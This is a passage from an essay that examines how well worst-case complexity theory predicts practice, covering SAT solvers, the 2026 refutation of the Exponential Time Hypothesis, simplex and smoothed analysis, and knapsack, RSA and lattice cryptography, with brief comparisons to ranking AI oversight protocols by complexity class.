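| Size and communities | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| Size and treewidth | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.91 |
| Size and backdoors | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| Best mixture for each set | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.93 |

On the industrial formulas, size barely predicts solving time, and adding community structure or treewidth helps little. The best combination leaves about 70 per cent of the variation unexplained. The Agile results look much better, but size alone gives 0.84 there, so structure adds little.

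The true relationship could be stronger than in these results, because Zulkoski and colleagues mostly had to use rough estimates of the measures, which weakens any correlation. Computing the measures exactly often takes longer than solving the formula. They also had to leave out many formulas, and the best industrial model covers only 420 of 1,238. Still, after two decades of work, nobody had a measure that could reliably predict whether an industrial formula would be easy. Mull and colleagues thought it likely that no single explanation covers every type of industrial formula.

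### Where theory does predict failure

Theory has done much better at predicting where CDCL fails. The predictions come from studying resolution, a proof system with a single rule. The rule lets us infer "w or u" from "v or w" and "not v or u", because if v is false, w must be true, and if v is true, u must be true. Every clause that CDCL learns follows from earlier clauses by this rule. In the example above, clauses 4 and 5 give clause 8. Clauses 6 and 7 give "not b or e", which together with clause 8 gives "not b". Clauses 1 and 2 give "b", which contradicts "not b".

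Whenever CDCL finds that a formula is unsatisfiable, it has in effect produced a resolution proof. If the shortest such proof has a billion steps, CDCL needs at least about a billion steps. Mull and colleagues explain that this holds however the solver chooses its variables, derives its clauses or schedules its restarts.

The classic example is the pigeonhole principle, which says that n + 1 pigeons don't fit into n holes if each hole holds only one. The SAT formula has a variable for each pigeon and hole, meaning "this pigeon is in this hole". One clause for each pigeon requires it to be in some hole, and one clause for each hole and pair of pigeons forbids the pair from sharing that hole. With 21 pigeons and 20 holes, this gives 420 variables and 4,221 clauses. In 1985, Armin Haken proved that the shortest resolution proofs that these formulas are unsatisfiable grow exponentially with the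 number of holes. Zulkoski and colleagues mention pigeonhole formulas among the crafted ones that are often very hard for CDCL despite being much smaller than industrial formulas.

People find the pigeonhole principle obvious because they can count, but resolution has no short way to express counting. Some other proof systems do, such as cutting planes, which works with inequalities and treats true as 1 and false as 0. Each of the 21 pigeons is in at least one hole, so the variables add up to at least 21. Each of the 20 holes has at most one pigeon, so the same variables add up to at most 20, which is a contradiction. Cutting planes is stronger than resolution and solves pigeonhole formulas in polynomial time, according to slides by CRIL, a French computer science laboratory.

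Haken's theorem also indicates what kind of change could help a CDCL solver. Mull and colleagues note that the lower bound still holds if preprocessing adds no clauses, or only clauses that follow by resolution. With symmetry breaking, a preprocessor can use the fact that all the pigeons are interchangeable to add clauses that fix an order among them. Those clauses don't follow from the formula, so the lower bound no longer applies. The solver that won the main track in 2026 combined Kissat, a CDCL solver, with a symmetry-breaking tool called Satsuma.

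Resolution also explains why solvers fail on random formulas. When the ratio of clauses to variables is in a certain range, unsatisfiable random formulas almost always need exponentially long resolution proofs, so typical formulas are hard, not just the worst ones. Zulkoski and colleagues found the random formulas from recent competitions too difficult for CDCL solvers, so they used formulas from 2007 and 2009 that their solver could finish in five minutes.

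None of these predictions come from SAT's NP-completeness, which applies equally to a million-variable industrial formula that takes a minute and to a 420-variable pigeonhole formula. The pigeonhole formulas are trivial in terms of complexity classes, because a program that recognises them can answer "unsatisfiable" at once. They are hard only for solvers that reason in a particular way, so the useful bound depends on the algorithm, not on the problem's complexity class.

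For oversight, the closest equivalent to Haken's theorem would be a proof that a particular protocol fails on a particular kind of question. Knowing that a protocol reaches PSPACE is more like knowing that SAT is NP-complete.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, the worst-case theory of SAT changed abruptly while the solvers and the industrial formulas stayed the same. This is close to a natural experiment on how much the theory matters in practice.

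P ≠ NP would mean only that SAT has no polynomial-time algorithm, which leaves room for algorithms much faster than exhaustive search. Theorists who wanted sharper predictions therefore made stronger assumptions. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which concerns 3-SAT, the version of SAT with at most three variables per clause. It states that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. The strong version, SETH, allows up to k variables per clause and states that no algorithm can reduce the exponent of exhaustive search by the same fixed fraction for every k. Both hypotheses were useful because many other lower bounds followed from them.

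The best algorithms had been consistent with ETH. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) gives the example of a 1985 algorithm whose running time grows like φⁿ, where φ is the golden ratio (about 1.618). This is about 2^(0.69n), which is better than 2ⁿ but still exponential.

OpenAI and Anthropic then refuted ETH, and SETH with it, within days of each other. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives OpenAI's bound in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, the running time is at most

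(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n · log log n / √log n)

The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the running time eventually falls below 2^(cn) for any positive c. But the fraction shrinks very slowly. With base-2 logarithms and a hidden constant of 1 in the exponent, it is still about 0.97 for a million variables, and it doesn't fall below the 1985 algorithm's 0.69 until n reaches about 10²⁶.

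The actual algorithm is even further from being useful. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, used the parameters in OpenAI's paper to calculate how large an input must be before the algorithm does more than exhaustive search. The version that achieves the bound above searches exhaustively on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the universe has about 80. The simpler version in the paper's main text does the same on every input with fewer than 2^(10^10) variables. Both versions therefore try all the assignments on any formula that fits in a computer's memory.

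Researchers soon simplified the proof. Cook quotes the abstract of a version by Shiva Kintali, which gives, for every fixed ε > 0, an algorithm that runs in time

C_ε · (n + m + 1)^(c_ε) · 2^(εn)

Even though one could choose ε = 0.01, this result may still be impractical, because C_ε and c_ε depend on ε. The theorem would be just as true if C_ε for that choice were larger than any number a computer could count to. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), also on Computational Complexity, Fortnow considered whether some version might eventually help with real SAT problems and wrote, "It will never beat CDCL."

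That is a forecast, and someone may yet find a practical idea in these proofs. But we can tell without benchmarks that OpenAI's algorithm itself would not help on an industrial formula. It lowered the worst-case exponent for 3-SAT from linear in n to less than linear, which theorists had widely assumed to be impossible, but it offers no gain on any formula that anyone could write down.

The new bound also shows that a faster algorithm for one NP-complete problem may not help with others. Subset Sum (finding numbers in a list that add up to a target) and the travelling salesman problem are NP-complete too, so both translate efficiently into 3-SAT, but Fortnow notes that the new algorithm doesn't help with either. The best known algorithms for them still take roughly 2^(n/2) and 2ⁿ steps, respectively. The new algorithm doesn't help because the translation adds too many variables. If a problem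 with n cities becomes a formula with n² variables, for example, an algorithm that is slightly better than exponential in n² is no help. The definition of NP-completeness doesn't account for this, because it allows a translation to increase the size of the input by any polynomial.

Earlier that month, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) had refuted the standard hardness hypotheses for two problems. It lowered the exponent of the running time from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM (finding three numbers that sum to zero) and from 3 to 2.9995 for all-pairs shortest paths. For a list of a million numbers, the lower 3SUM exponent would by itself save about 1 per cent of the time.

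These results show that worst-case bounds can improve dramatically without affecting practice, but not that every improvement would leave practice unchanged. An algorithm that solved SAT in, say, 10n² steps would prove that P = NP and change practice very quickly.

### What Vardi and Fortnow expected

Vardi and Fortnow had argued about the practical meaning of such hypotheses ten years earlier. In a 2016 letter in Communications of the ACM, which he then edited, Vardi complained about press reports on two results. One was László Babai's new algorithm for deciding whether two graphs are the same apart from their labels. Journalists had called it efficient, although its running time grew faster than any polynomial. The other was a proof that computing edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one string into another) takes essentially quadratic time unless SETH is false. Journalists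 took this to mean that nobody would ever find a faster method.

Vardi thought that people who get used to making assumptions of this kind find it easier to make stronger ones, which he called a moral hazard. He argued that the only evidence for SETH was that nobody had found a fast enough algorithm, while most progress in complexity theory over the previous 40 years had come from discovering clever new algorithms. If he had to bet, he would bet on more new algorithms. He also wanted theorists to refine their assumptions to match which problems people can solve in practice.

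Fortnow replied in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), on the Computational Complexity blog. He agreed that nobody could be completely confident in SETH. But theorists can't yet prove strong lower bounds outright, so they have to assume something. He thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove these assumptions soon, and that the assumptions therefore "do point to the extreme hardness" of problems such as computing edit distance in less than quadratic time.

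Vardi bet correctly, since a new algorithm refuted SETH. But Fortnow's more practical claim was also right, because SETH survived for another ten years and its refutation did not provide a usable algorithm. In 2026 Fortnow pointed out that the consequences of ETH and SETH could still be true even though the hypotheses are false. Someone who decided in 2016, because of SETH, that a much faster edit-distance program wasn't worth looking for would have reasoned from a false premise, but the refutation would not have given them such a program.

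Theorists therefore disagree about what worst-case analysis is for. Aaronson compares it to the frictionless surfaces and ideal springs that physicists use even though they know real surfaces have friction. The machine learning researcher Ben Recht is much more critical. In *Galactus the Devourer* (2026), he traces the idea back to Jack Edmonds, who in 1965 needed a way to say that his algorithm for pairing up points in a graph was good. Edmonds proposed judging algorithms by how their running time grows, but warned that a rigid criterion could hold back useful algorithms that didn't meet it. Recht thinks the field forgot this warning and ended up with results that have little to do with real computing.

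Aaronson's comparison is a fair defence of the theory, but an engineer can measure friction and add it to the equations, and SAT researchers have no equally good correction. The structural measures were an attempt at one, but they account for less than a third of the variation in solving time on industrial formulas. A ranking of oversight protocols by complexity class would need a similar correction, for judges who make mistakes and models that don't play perfectly, before anyone could use it to forecast how accurate a protocol will be.

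## Linear programming, where practice reversed the worst-case ranking

Linear programming is a closer parallel to ranking oversight protocols than SAT is, because several methods solve the same problem and theorists have ranked them by their worst-case guarantees.

A linear program asks for the largest or smallest value of a linear expression whose variables must satisfy a list of linear constraints. Suppose a bakery earns £3 on each cake and £2 on each loaf. It can bake at most four items a day and has enough sugar for three cakes. With x cakes and y loaves, the program is:

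maximise 3x + 2y, subject to x + y ≤ 4, x ≤ 3, x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0

The allowed combinations form a four-sided region with corners at (0, 0), (3, 0), (3, 1) and (0, 4). If a linear program has a best solution, it has one at a corner, so it is enough to search the corners.

George Dantzig's simplex method, which dates from the 1940s, starts at one corner and keeps moving along an edge to a better one. From (0, 0) it might move to (3, 0), which earns £9, and then to (3, 1), which earns £11. The other neighbour of (3, 1) is (0, 4), which earns £8, so the method stops. Because the problem is linear, a corner with no better neighbour is the best point in the region. Each move is called a pivot, and a pivot rule determines which neighbour to move to when several are better.

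The number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of variables, but simplex usually visits very few of them. Huiberts, Lee and Zhang (2024), in *Upper and Lower Bounds on the Smoothed Complexity of the Simplex Method*, cite evidence that simplex typically solves a program with d variables and n constraints in a number of pivots proportional to d + n.

### The Klee–Minty cube

In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed linear programs on which the simplex method visits every corner. Bach, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Smoothed Analysis*, describe a version with an adjustable constant. With three variables and a constant of 1/4, it is:

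maximise x₃, subject to
0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1
x₁/4 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1 − x₁/4
x₂/4 ≤ x₃ ≤ 1 − x₂/4

The region is a slightly squashed cube. At each corner, every variable is at its lower or upper limit. A pivot switches one variable to its other limit, and the later variables shift a little because their limits depend on it. Bland's rule, a standard pivot rule, switches the lowest-numbered variable that improves the objective.

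| Corner | Variable switched | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (start) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | x₁ | 1 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| 3 | x₂ | 1 | 3/4 | 3/16 |
| 4 | x₁ | 0 | 1 | 4/16 |
| 5 | x₃ | 0 | 1 | 12/16 |
| 6 | x₁ | 1 | 3/4 | 13/16 |
| 7 | x₂ | 1 | 1/4 | 15/16 |
| 8 | x₁ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The method takes seven pivots and visits all eight corners, although switching x₃ at the start would have reached the best corner in one pivot. It goes through four corners with x₃ at its lower limit, then through the other four in reverse order with x₃ at its upper limit. Each extra variable doubles the number of corners visited, so d variables take 2^d − 1 pivots. With 50 variables, that is about 10¹⁵ pivots, or 36 years at a million per second.

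Researchers later found similar bad cases for almost every major pivot rule, but until November 2026 nobody knew whether some other rule could guarantee a polynomial number of pivots. Such a guarantee requires a path of polynomial length along the edges between any two corners. In 1957 Warren Hirsch asked whether n − d edges are always enough. Huiberts recounts in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but it exceeded Hirsch's limit by only 5 per cent. That left open the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which says that some polynomial limit holds. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) reports that OpenAI has now disproved it. On the regions that disprove the conjecture, a simplex method that starts at the wrong corner will therefore need more than a polynomial number of pivots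 under any rule. This settles the worst case for simplex, but it doesn't make any solver slower on the programs people actually solve.

### Two methods with better guarantees

In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that the ellipsoid method solves linear programs in polynomial time. It starts with an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) large enough to contain every solution. If the centre is not a solution, the method finds a plane that cuts away at least half of the ellipsoid without losing any solutions, and draws a smaller ellipsoid around what is left. It repeats this until the ellipsoid is tiny.

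The ellipsoid method has a clearly better worst-case guarantee than simplex, but it was much slower in practice. *Optimization in Theory and Practice* (Wright, 2025) describes the method's effect on practical computation as negligible and explains that its worst-case running time turned out to be typical. With d variables, each step multiplies the ellipsoid's volume by about e^(−1/(2d)), a reduction of only 0.5 per cent when d is 100. At that size, gaining one more decimal digit of accuracy means shrinking the ellipsoid tenfold in every direction, which divides its volume by 10¹⁰⁰ and takes about 46,000 steps. If the same problem had 1,000 constraints, simplex would typically need on the order of 1,100 pivots to solve it.

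Narendra Karmarkar's 1984 algorithm also ran in polynomial time, and it led to interior-point methods, which move through the inside of the region and work well in practice. A common version adds a penalty that grows without limit near the boundary, then gradually reduces it so that the best point moves towards the solution. Wright notes that early claims about the speed of Karmarkar's own algorithm didn't hold up, but that its successors compete with simplex and are important for large problems.

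Even among interior-point methods, a better worst-case guarantee does not reliably mean a faster method. According to Wright, the most successful practical approach most closely resembles methods whose bound on the number of steps grows like n², where n is now the number of variables. Methods whose bound grows like √n are somewhat slower, even though their bound is a million times smaller for 10,000 variables, ignoring constants. Wright also describes a parameter that controls how closely a method must stay to its ideal path. The guarantee is best when the parameter is about 1/2, but a value such as 1/1,000, which makes the bound about 170 times larger, works better in practice.

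There is now a method with an even stronger guarantee. The bounds for the ellipsoid and interior-point methods depend on how many digits the numbers in the program have, or on how accurate the answer must be. A strongly polynomial algorithm has a bound on arithmetic operations that depends only on the number of variables and constraints. In October 2026, *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity* still called finding one "an outstanding open question". OpenAI found one the following month. Huiberts counts this problem and the one addressed by the Hirsch result as the two big open problems in optimisation. The ellipsoid method's history is a reason not to expect the new algorithm to replace simplex before anyone has timed it.

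### How far the parallel goes

The ellipsoid method has a better worst-case guarantee than simplex but works less well in practice, so it is a clear counterexample to the idea that, of two procedures for the same task, the one with the better guarantee will work better. The worst-case ranking of these two methods was also better established than most of the list in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*. Theorists had proved that the ellipsoid method always runs in polynomial time and that simplex with the usual pivot rules sometimes doesn't, whereas most entries in Hubinger's list are only lower bounds.

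But one reversal doesn't show that worst-case rankings are usually wrong. Interior-point methods, for example, have good worst-case guarantees and also perform well in practice. Roughgarden (2020), in the introduction to *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms*, gives worst-case analysis a "middling grade" for ranking algorithms, because its rankings are a good guide on many basic problems and a bad one on others. For sorting long lists, it correctly ranks a method that takes about n log n steps above one that takes n². Roughgarden says it predicts performance accurately only when an algorithm performs about equally well on all inputs of the same size. The ellipsoid method roughly fits this description, but simplex doesn't. My guess is that oversight protocols are more like simplex, because two questions of the same length can differ enormously in how easy they are to judge.

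The rankings also measure different things. Simplex and the ellipsoid method both find the right answer, so their ranking compares only speed. An oversight protocol's complexity class describes which questions it gets right under ideal play, so a bad choice of protocol could mean accepting false answers rather than just wasting computer time.

Mistakes are also much easier to discover in linear programming. Engineers can run both methods and compare the times, and they can check the answer without trusting either method. In the bakery example, doubling the constraint x + y ≤ 4 and adding x ≤ 3 gives 3x + 2y ≤ 11, which proves that no plan earns more than £11. Every linear program with a best solution has a proof of this kind. Most of the questions on which people want help supervising AI have no such check, so a bad ranking of protocols could go unnoticed for longer.

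Worst-case analysis was more useful for guiding research than for ranking algorithms. Wright credits the search for polynomial algorithms with leading to interior-point methods, and says that commercial simplex programs improved vastly once they had to compete with these methods. Complexity classes could similarly help researchers invent better oversight protocols, even if they are a poor way to choose among existing ones.

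### Smoothed analysis

By the 1970s, theorists knew that the simplex method worked very well in practice and had a proof that it could fail badly. They first tried to explain this by averaging the number of pivots over random programs. For one distribution of programs with d variables and n constraints, the average grows like d^(3/2)·√(log n). With 100 variables and 1,000 constraints, that is about 2,600 pivots, which is quite close to the number seen in practice. But random programs lack the structure of real ones, so this average doesn't explain why simplex is fast on those.

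Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced a compromise in 2001, which they set out in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*. An adversary chooses the worst possible program, and then small random noise changes its numbers. Write the program as "maximise c·x subject to Ax ≤ b", and let T(A, b, c) be the number of pivots a given simplex method takes on it. Huiberts and colleagues define the method's smoothed complexity as:

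SC(n, d, σ) = max over A, b, c of E[ T(A + G, b + g, c) ]

Here each row of A, together with its entry in b, has length at most 1. The entries of G and g are independent normal random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and E is the average over this noise. The smoothed complexity approaches the worst case as σ shrinks to zero, and an average case as σ grows and the noise outweighs the original program. A method has polynomial smoothed complexity if SC is at most a polynomial in n, d and 1/σ.

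A linear program can therefore make the smoothed complexity large only if nearby programs are also slow to solve on average. The Klee–Minty cube relies on a precise arrangement of its corners, which this kind of noise tends to disrupt.

The proofs use the shadow vertex rule, under which the method follows the outline of the region's shadow on a plane. This shadow is a polygon, and the number of pivots is at most its number of corners. Bach and Huiberts (2025), in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method*, show that after noise is added, most corners have either a long edge beside them or a sharp turn. The turns add up to 360 degrees and the outline has a limited length (suitably measured), so there can't be many such corners. They also randomly choose one of the directions that define the plane, which improves the bound further.

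The table shows the bounds for d = 100, n = 1,000 and σ = 0.01, ignoring constant factors and using natural logarithms. Noise of this size is not especially small, since a typical entry in a row of length 1 with 100 entries is about 0.1, and the noise changes it by about a tenth.

| Source of the estimate | Formula | Pivots |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case for some pivot rules | 2^d | 10³⁰ |
| Spielman and Teng | σ^(−30) · d^55 · n^86 | 10⁴²⁸ |
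| Huiberts and colleagues | σ^(−3/2) · d^(13/4) · (log n)^(7/4) | 9 × 10¹⁰ |
| Bach and Huiberts | σ^(−1/2) · d^(11/4) · (log n)^(7/4) | 9 × 10⁷ |
| Typical in practice | d + n | 1,100 |

The second row is 10⁶⁰ × 10¹¹⁰ × 10²⁵⁸. The next two rows understate the bounds, because their formulas apply only to smaller noise. The theorem by Huiberts and colleagues requires σ to be at most 1/(8d√(log n)), which is about 0.0005 here. The full algorithm in Bach and Huiberts treats any noise above 1/(d^(3/2) log d), or about 0.0002, as if it were that value. With these values, the bounds rise to about 9 × 10¹² and 6 × 10⁸.

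Spielman and Teng's bound is too large to be a useful estimate at this size. Each corner is a point where 100 of the 1,000 constraints hold exactly, so there are fewer than 10¹⁴⁰ corners. A simplex method that always improves the objective can't visit any corner twice, so it needs fewer than 10¹⁴⁰ pivots, which is already far below their bound. The bound mattered because it was polynomial. Later work reduced it by about 420 orders of magnitude, but even the latest bound is around 100,000 times the typical number of pivots, or 600,000 times with the correction for noise.

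Better analysis of the noise won't close this gap. Bach and Huiberts prove that some programs need at least on the order of σ^(−1/2) pivots, up to a logarithmic factor, under any pivot rule. Their examples are unrealistic because they have exponentially many constraints, but they imply that any large further improvement must come mainly from the dependence on d and n.

### Modelling real programs and real solvers

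Bach and colleagues argue that smoothed analysis is good mathematics but explains practice poorly, because the noise it adds doesn't resemble anything in real linear programs.

They point out that in most real programs fewer than 0.1 per cent of the entries in the constraint matrix are non-zero, while the noise makes every entry non-zero. The result fails if one adds noise only to the non-zero entries, because the Klee–Minty cube with a constant of 1/4 still takes exponentially many pivots under Bland's rule after small changes to those entries.

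The noise is also hard to interpret as measurement error or rounding. One constraint in PILOT4, a standard test program, has coefficients such as −15.79081 and 717.562256. Random changes of 0.1 per cent to such coefficients make the original solution violate the constraint by 150 per cent on average. The coefficients are probably related in ways that independent noise destroys. Smoothed analysis gives better guarantees when there is more noise, whereas solver manuals tell users to enter their numbers as precisely as possible.

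Bach and colleagues propose a "by-the-book" analysis, which starts by finding out how people write linear programs and how solvers work. They read textbooks, manuals and source code, and interviewed developers. They found three relevant practices:

- Users and solvers rescale programs so that the numbers are neither very large nor very small.
- Solvers accept answers that violate constraints slightly, typically by up to about 10⁻⁶.
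- Many solvers deliberately add small random changes to the limits or the objective, of about the same size as this tolerance.

Their model leaves the constraint matrix alone, so it allows for programs whose entries are mostly zero. The randomness comes from the solver, which changes the limits slightly and picks a random starting objective. If the program is well scaled, the expected number of pivots is polynomial. Apart from a further logarithmic factor, the main bound grows like

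d^(3/2) · √(M · log n / η)

where M is the average width of the allowed region and η is the size of the random changes. The formula may explain something that developers had noticed without knowing why, which is that larger random changes tend to make solvers faster.

The bound is not much closer to the pivot counts seen in practice. For 100 variables, 1,000 constraints, a region as wide as a unit cube and a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, it gives about 2 × 10⁷ pivots before the logarithmic factor. Its advantage is that people can check its assumptions. Bach and colleagues measured the widths of regions in two standard collections of programs. Most regions in one collection were narrower than a unit cube with the same number of variables, but those in the other were often much wider, perhaps because the programs were poorly scaled.

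Some of the model's assumptions are still unrealistic. It uses exact arithmetic and the shadow vertex rule mainly because they make the proof manageable. Google's solver Glop can make random changes to the objective, but this option is off by default. If Glop is still fast on most programs without it, the random changes can't fully explain its speed.

Engineers had relied on simplex for more than 50 years before smoothed analysis, and for nearly 80 before a theory that also modelled the solver. The nearest counterpart to these theories in oversight so far is the stability condition in prover–estimator debate, which limits the protocol's guarantee to arguments that tolerate small errors in the probabilities assigned to their steps. That condition restricts the inputs, as a model of real linear programs does, but it doesn't describe how a trained model or a human judge will behave.

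## Why cryptography needs more than worst-case hardness

SAT solvers and the simplex method are fast in practice because engineers seldom give them worst-case inputs. Cryptographers, by contrast, need a problem that is hard on the inputs that occur in practice, which are randomly generated keys.

Suppose one in a million of a cipher's keys takes a billion years to break and every other key takes a second. The worst-case time is a billion years, but the cipher protects almost nobody. Impagliazzo (1995) explains in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* that the mere existence of hard instances is no use for cryptography. We need a way to generate instances so that almost all of them are hard.

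### Average-case hardness and one-way functions

To study how hard a problem is on typical inputs, theorists pair it with a probability distribution over its inputs. The obvious measure of difficulty is then the expected running time, but under that measure, whether a problem counts as easy can depend on the machine. For example, an algorithm that takes n steps on most inputs of size n and 2ⁿ steps on a fraction 1/2ⁿ of them has an expected time of only about n + 1. On a slower machine that squares every running time, the rare inputs take 4ⁿ steps and the expected time rises to more than 2ⁿ.

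Leonid Levin's definition avoids this. In Impagliazzo's equivalent version, a problem is easy on average if some algorithm, given any failure rate δ, answers correctly on all but a fraction δ of the inputs, outputs "don't know" on the rest, and runs in time polynomial in n and 1/δ. A problem has average-case hardness if no such algorithm exists. A cipher needs even more, because a problem could be hard in this sense and still be easy on 90 per cent of its inputs.

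Cryptographers also need someone to know the answer, which is where one-way functions come in. A function f is one-way if it is easy to compute but hard to reverse on typical inputs. More exactly, for every efficient algorithm A and every constant c, a random x of length n satisfies

Pr[ f(A(f(x))) = f(x) ] < 1/n^c

once n is large enough. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate, because multiplication is quick and nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes. One-way functions can exist only if P ≠ NP, since checking a proposed x is easy and P = NP would turn the check into a method for finding x. But nobody has proved that P ≠ NP would be enough.

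### A knapsack cipher and RSA

In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published one of the first public-key ciphers, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a published key but only the holder of a secret key can read it. They built it on Subset Sum (cryptographers call it the knapsack problem), the NP-complete problem of finding numbers in a list that add up to a target.

Some knapsacks are easy, though. In the list 1, 3, 5, 11, 21, 44, each number is larger than the sum of all the earlier ones, so we never need to search. To make 61, for example, we have to use 44, because the other numbers add up to only 41. That leaves 17, so 21 is too big and we have to use 11. The remaining 6 must be 5 + 1.

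The owner of the key starts with an easy list and disguises it. Here she multiplies each number by 40 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret list | 1 | 3 | 5 | 11 | 21 | 44 |
| Public list | 40 | 23 | 6 | 52 | 64 | 14 |

To send 101101, a sender adds the first, third, fourth and sixth public numbers and transmits the total, 112. The owner multiplies 112 by 17, which reverses the multiplication by 40 because 17 × 40 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. Her product leaves a remainder of 61, and she solves the easy knapsack above for that total. An eavesdropper has only 112 and the jumbled list, so he seems to face an NP-complete problem.

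But very few lists are disguised easy ones. With six numbers and a divisor of 97, there are 2,030 secret lists and 96 multipliers, which give at most 194,880 public lists. There are about 783 billion lists of six numbers between 1 and 96, so fewer than one in four million could be a public key. The proof that knapsacks are hard concerns arbitrary lists, so it would hold even if all 194,880 public lists were trivial to solve.

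In 1982 Adi Shamir found a polynomial-time attack that used the hidden structure to break almost all keys of the basic system. Scientific American reported that he had shown how to solve the knapsack problem itself, and Lenstra corrected this mistake in *Integer Programming and Cryptography*. Shamir had broken the cipher without making any progress on the NP-complete problem. Others then broke more elaborate versions. One later attack required only that the numbers in the list be large compared with how many there were, regardless of how the designer had built the list. By 1988, when *A Knapsack-Type Public Key Cryptosystem Based on Arithmetic in Finite Fields* proposed another such scheme, several knapsack ciphers had fallen, but nobody had an efficient attack on the ciphers built on number theory.

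The best known of those is RSA, which Shamir had invented with Ronald Rivest and Leonard Adleman. Anyone who can factor the product of two large primes can break it. Factoring is in NP, but theorists don't believe it is NP-complete. The full list of N's prime factors is a short proof of the answer to "does N have a prime factor below k?", whether that answer is yes or no. If a problem with short proofs for both answers were NP-complete, every unsatisfiable SAT formula would also have a short proof that it is unsatisfiable, which most theorists doubt.

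A designer choosing by complexity class would therefore have picked the knapsack cipher. RSA outlasted it by decades because of the instances it uses. Most whole numbers have a small factor that is easy to find (half are even), and RSA avoids these numbers by multiplying two large random primes. Merkle and Hellman had to start with easy instances so that the key's owner could decrypt, and they did not disguise those instances well enough.

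RSA's security is now less certain. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could factor efficiently. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency advised operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. The agency cited discoveries by AI companies that affect some systems in use. The official wording collected in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026) doesn't name RSA, and the experts quoted there disagree about RSA. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, advised people to assume that it is affected, while the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda thought it might still serve as a stopgap. Nobody has publicly broken RSA at the key sizes now recommended, but its users are preparing to replace it.

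### When the worst case does protect typical keys

For some problems, a proof called a worst-case to average-case reduction connects the hardest instances to typical ones. It gives a method for solving every instance using a program that only solves random ones.

Discrete logarithms offer a simple example. Which power of 2 leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 11? We can multiply 9 by a random power of 2, say 2³, to get 72, which leaves a remainder of 6. If a program finds that 2⁹ also leaves 6, the answer to the original question is 9 − 3 = 6. Because the power is random, the new question is equally likely to be any of the ten possible ones. With a much larger divisor, a program that could solve only 1 per cent of questions would therefore solve any given question after about 100 tries. So for a given divisor, either nearly all the questions are hard or none are. The argument doesn't show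 that any particular divisor is a safe choice.

Miklós Ajtai proved a stronger result of this kind for lattices in 1996. A lattice is a regular grid of points in n dimensions, made up of every point we can reach by adding whole-number multiples of n given arrows. Finding a short route from one point to another is hard when the given arrows are long and point in awkward directions. Ajtai showed that a program for solving random instances of one lattice problem would let us find fairly short routes in every lattice of a related dimension. So if even a few of those lattices are hard, the random instances are hard too.

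In 2005 Oded Regev extended this approach to learning with errors, or LWE, which is more convenient for building ciphers. Someone picks secret numbers, such as s = 4 and t = 9, and publishes equations about them that are slightly wrong. Working with remainders after division by 17, 3s + 5t is 6 but might be published as 7, and 11s + 2t is 11 but might be published as 10. School algebra would recover s and t if the equations were exact, but nobody knows an efficient method when there are errors and hundreds of unknowns. Regev proved that an efficient program for random LWE instances would give an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating the shortest route in every lattice. Chen (2024), in *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems*, used this theorem to argue that a new quantum algorithm for LWE would handle all n-dimensional lattices to within a factor of about n^4.5. The new algorithm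 had a flaw, but the step from LWE to all lattices was sound.

This is the strongest argument for worst-case theory in cryptography, because a designer who uses LWE within the settings the theorem covers can't make Merkle and Hellman's mistake of generating only easy instances. But the guarantee depends on an assumption about lattices that is different from P ≠ NP. Regev's theorem concerns approximate answers, and theorists don't believe that finding them is NP-hard when the approximation is as loose as the theorem allows.

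### From a proof to a key size

The post-quantum standards in use mostly rely on module lattices, whose extra algebraic structure makes keys smaller. Reductions exist for these too, but they start from the hardest structured lattices, which could be easier than the hardest lattices in general. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic released a quantum algorithm, found by AI, that solves some module-lattice problems on very large inputs much faster than anyone had expected. Aaronson (2026) writes in *Now It Can Be Told* that he had asked years earlier why the standards bodies wanted to "dance on the ledge" instead of accepting larger keys and less structure.

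The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), some of whose members Anthropic had briefed two weeks earlier, gives the running time in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). For a fixed number of structured components, it grows like

n^O(log n)

where n is the size of each component. The standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA have n = 256. With base-2 logarithms and a hidden constant of 1, the formula gives 256⁸, or 2⁶⁴, which might sound alarming. CIRG estimated the real cost and found that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few for the smallest keys. Older attacks, which are already far beyond practical reach, are much cheaper than this one.

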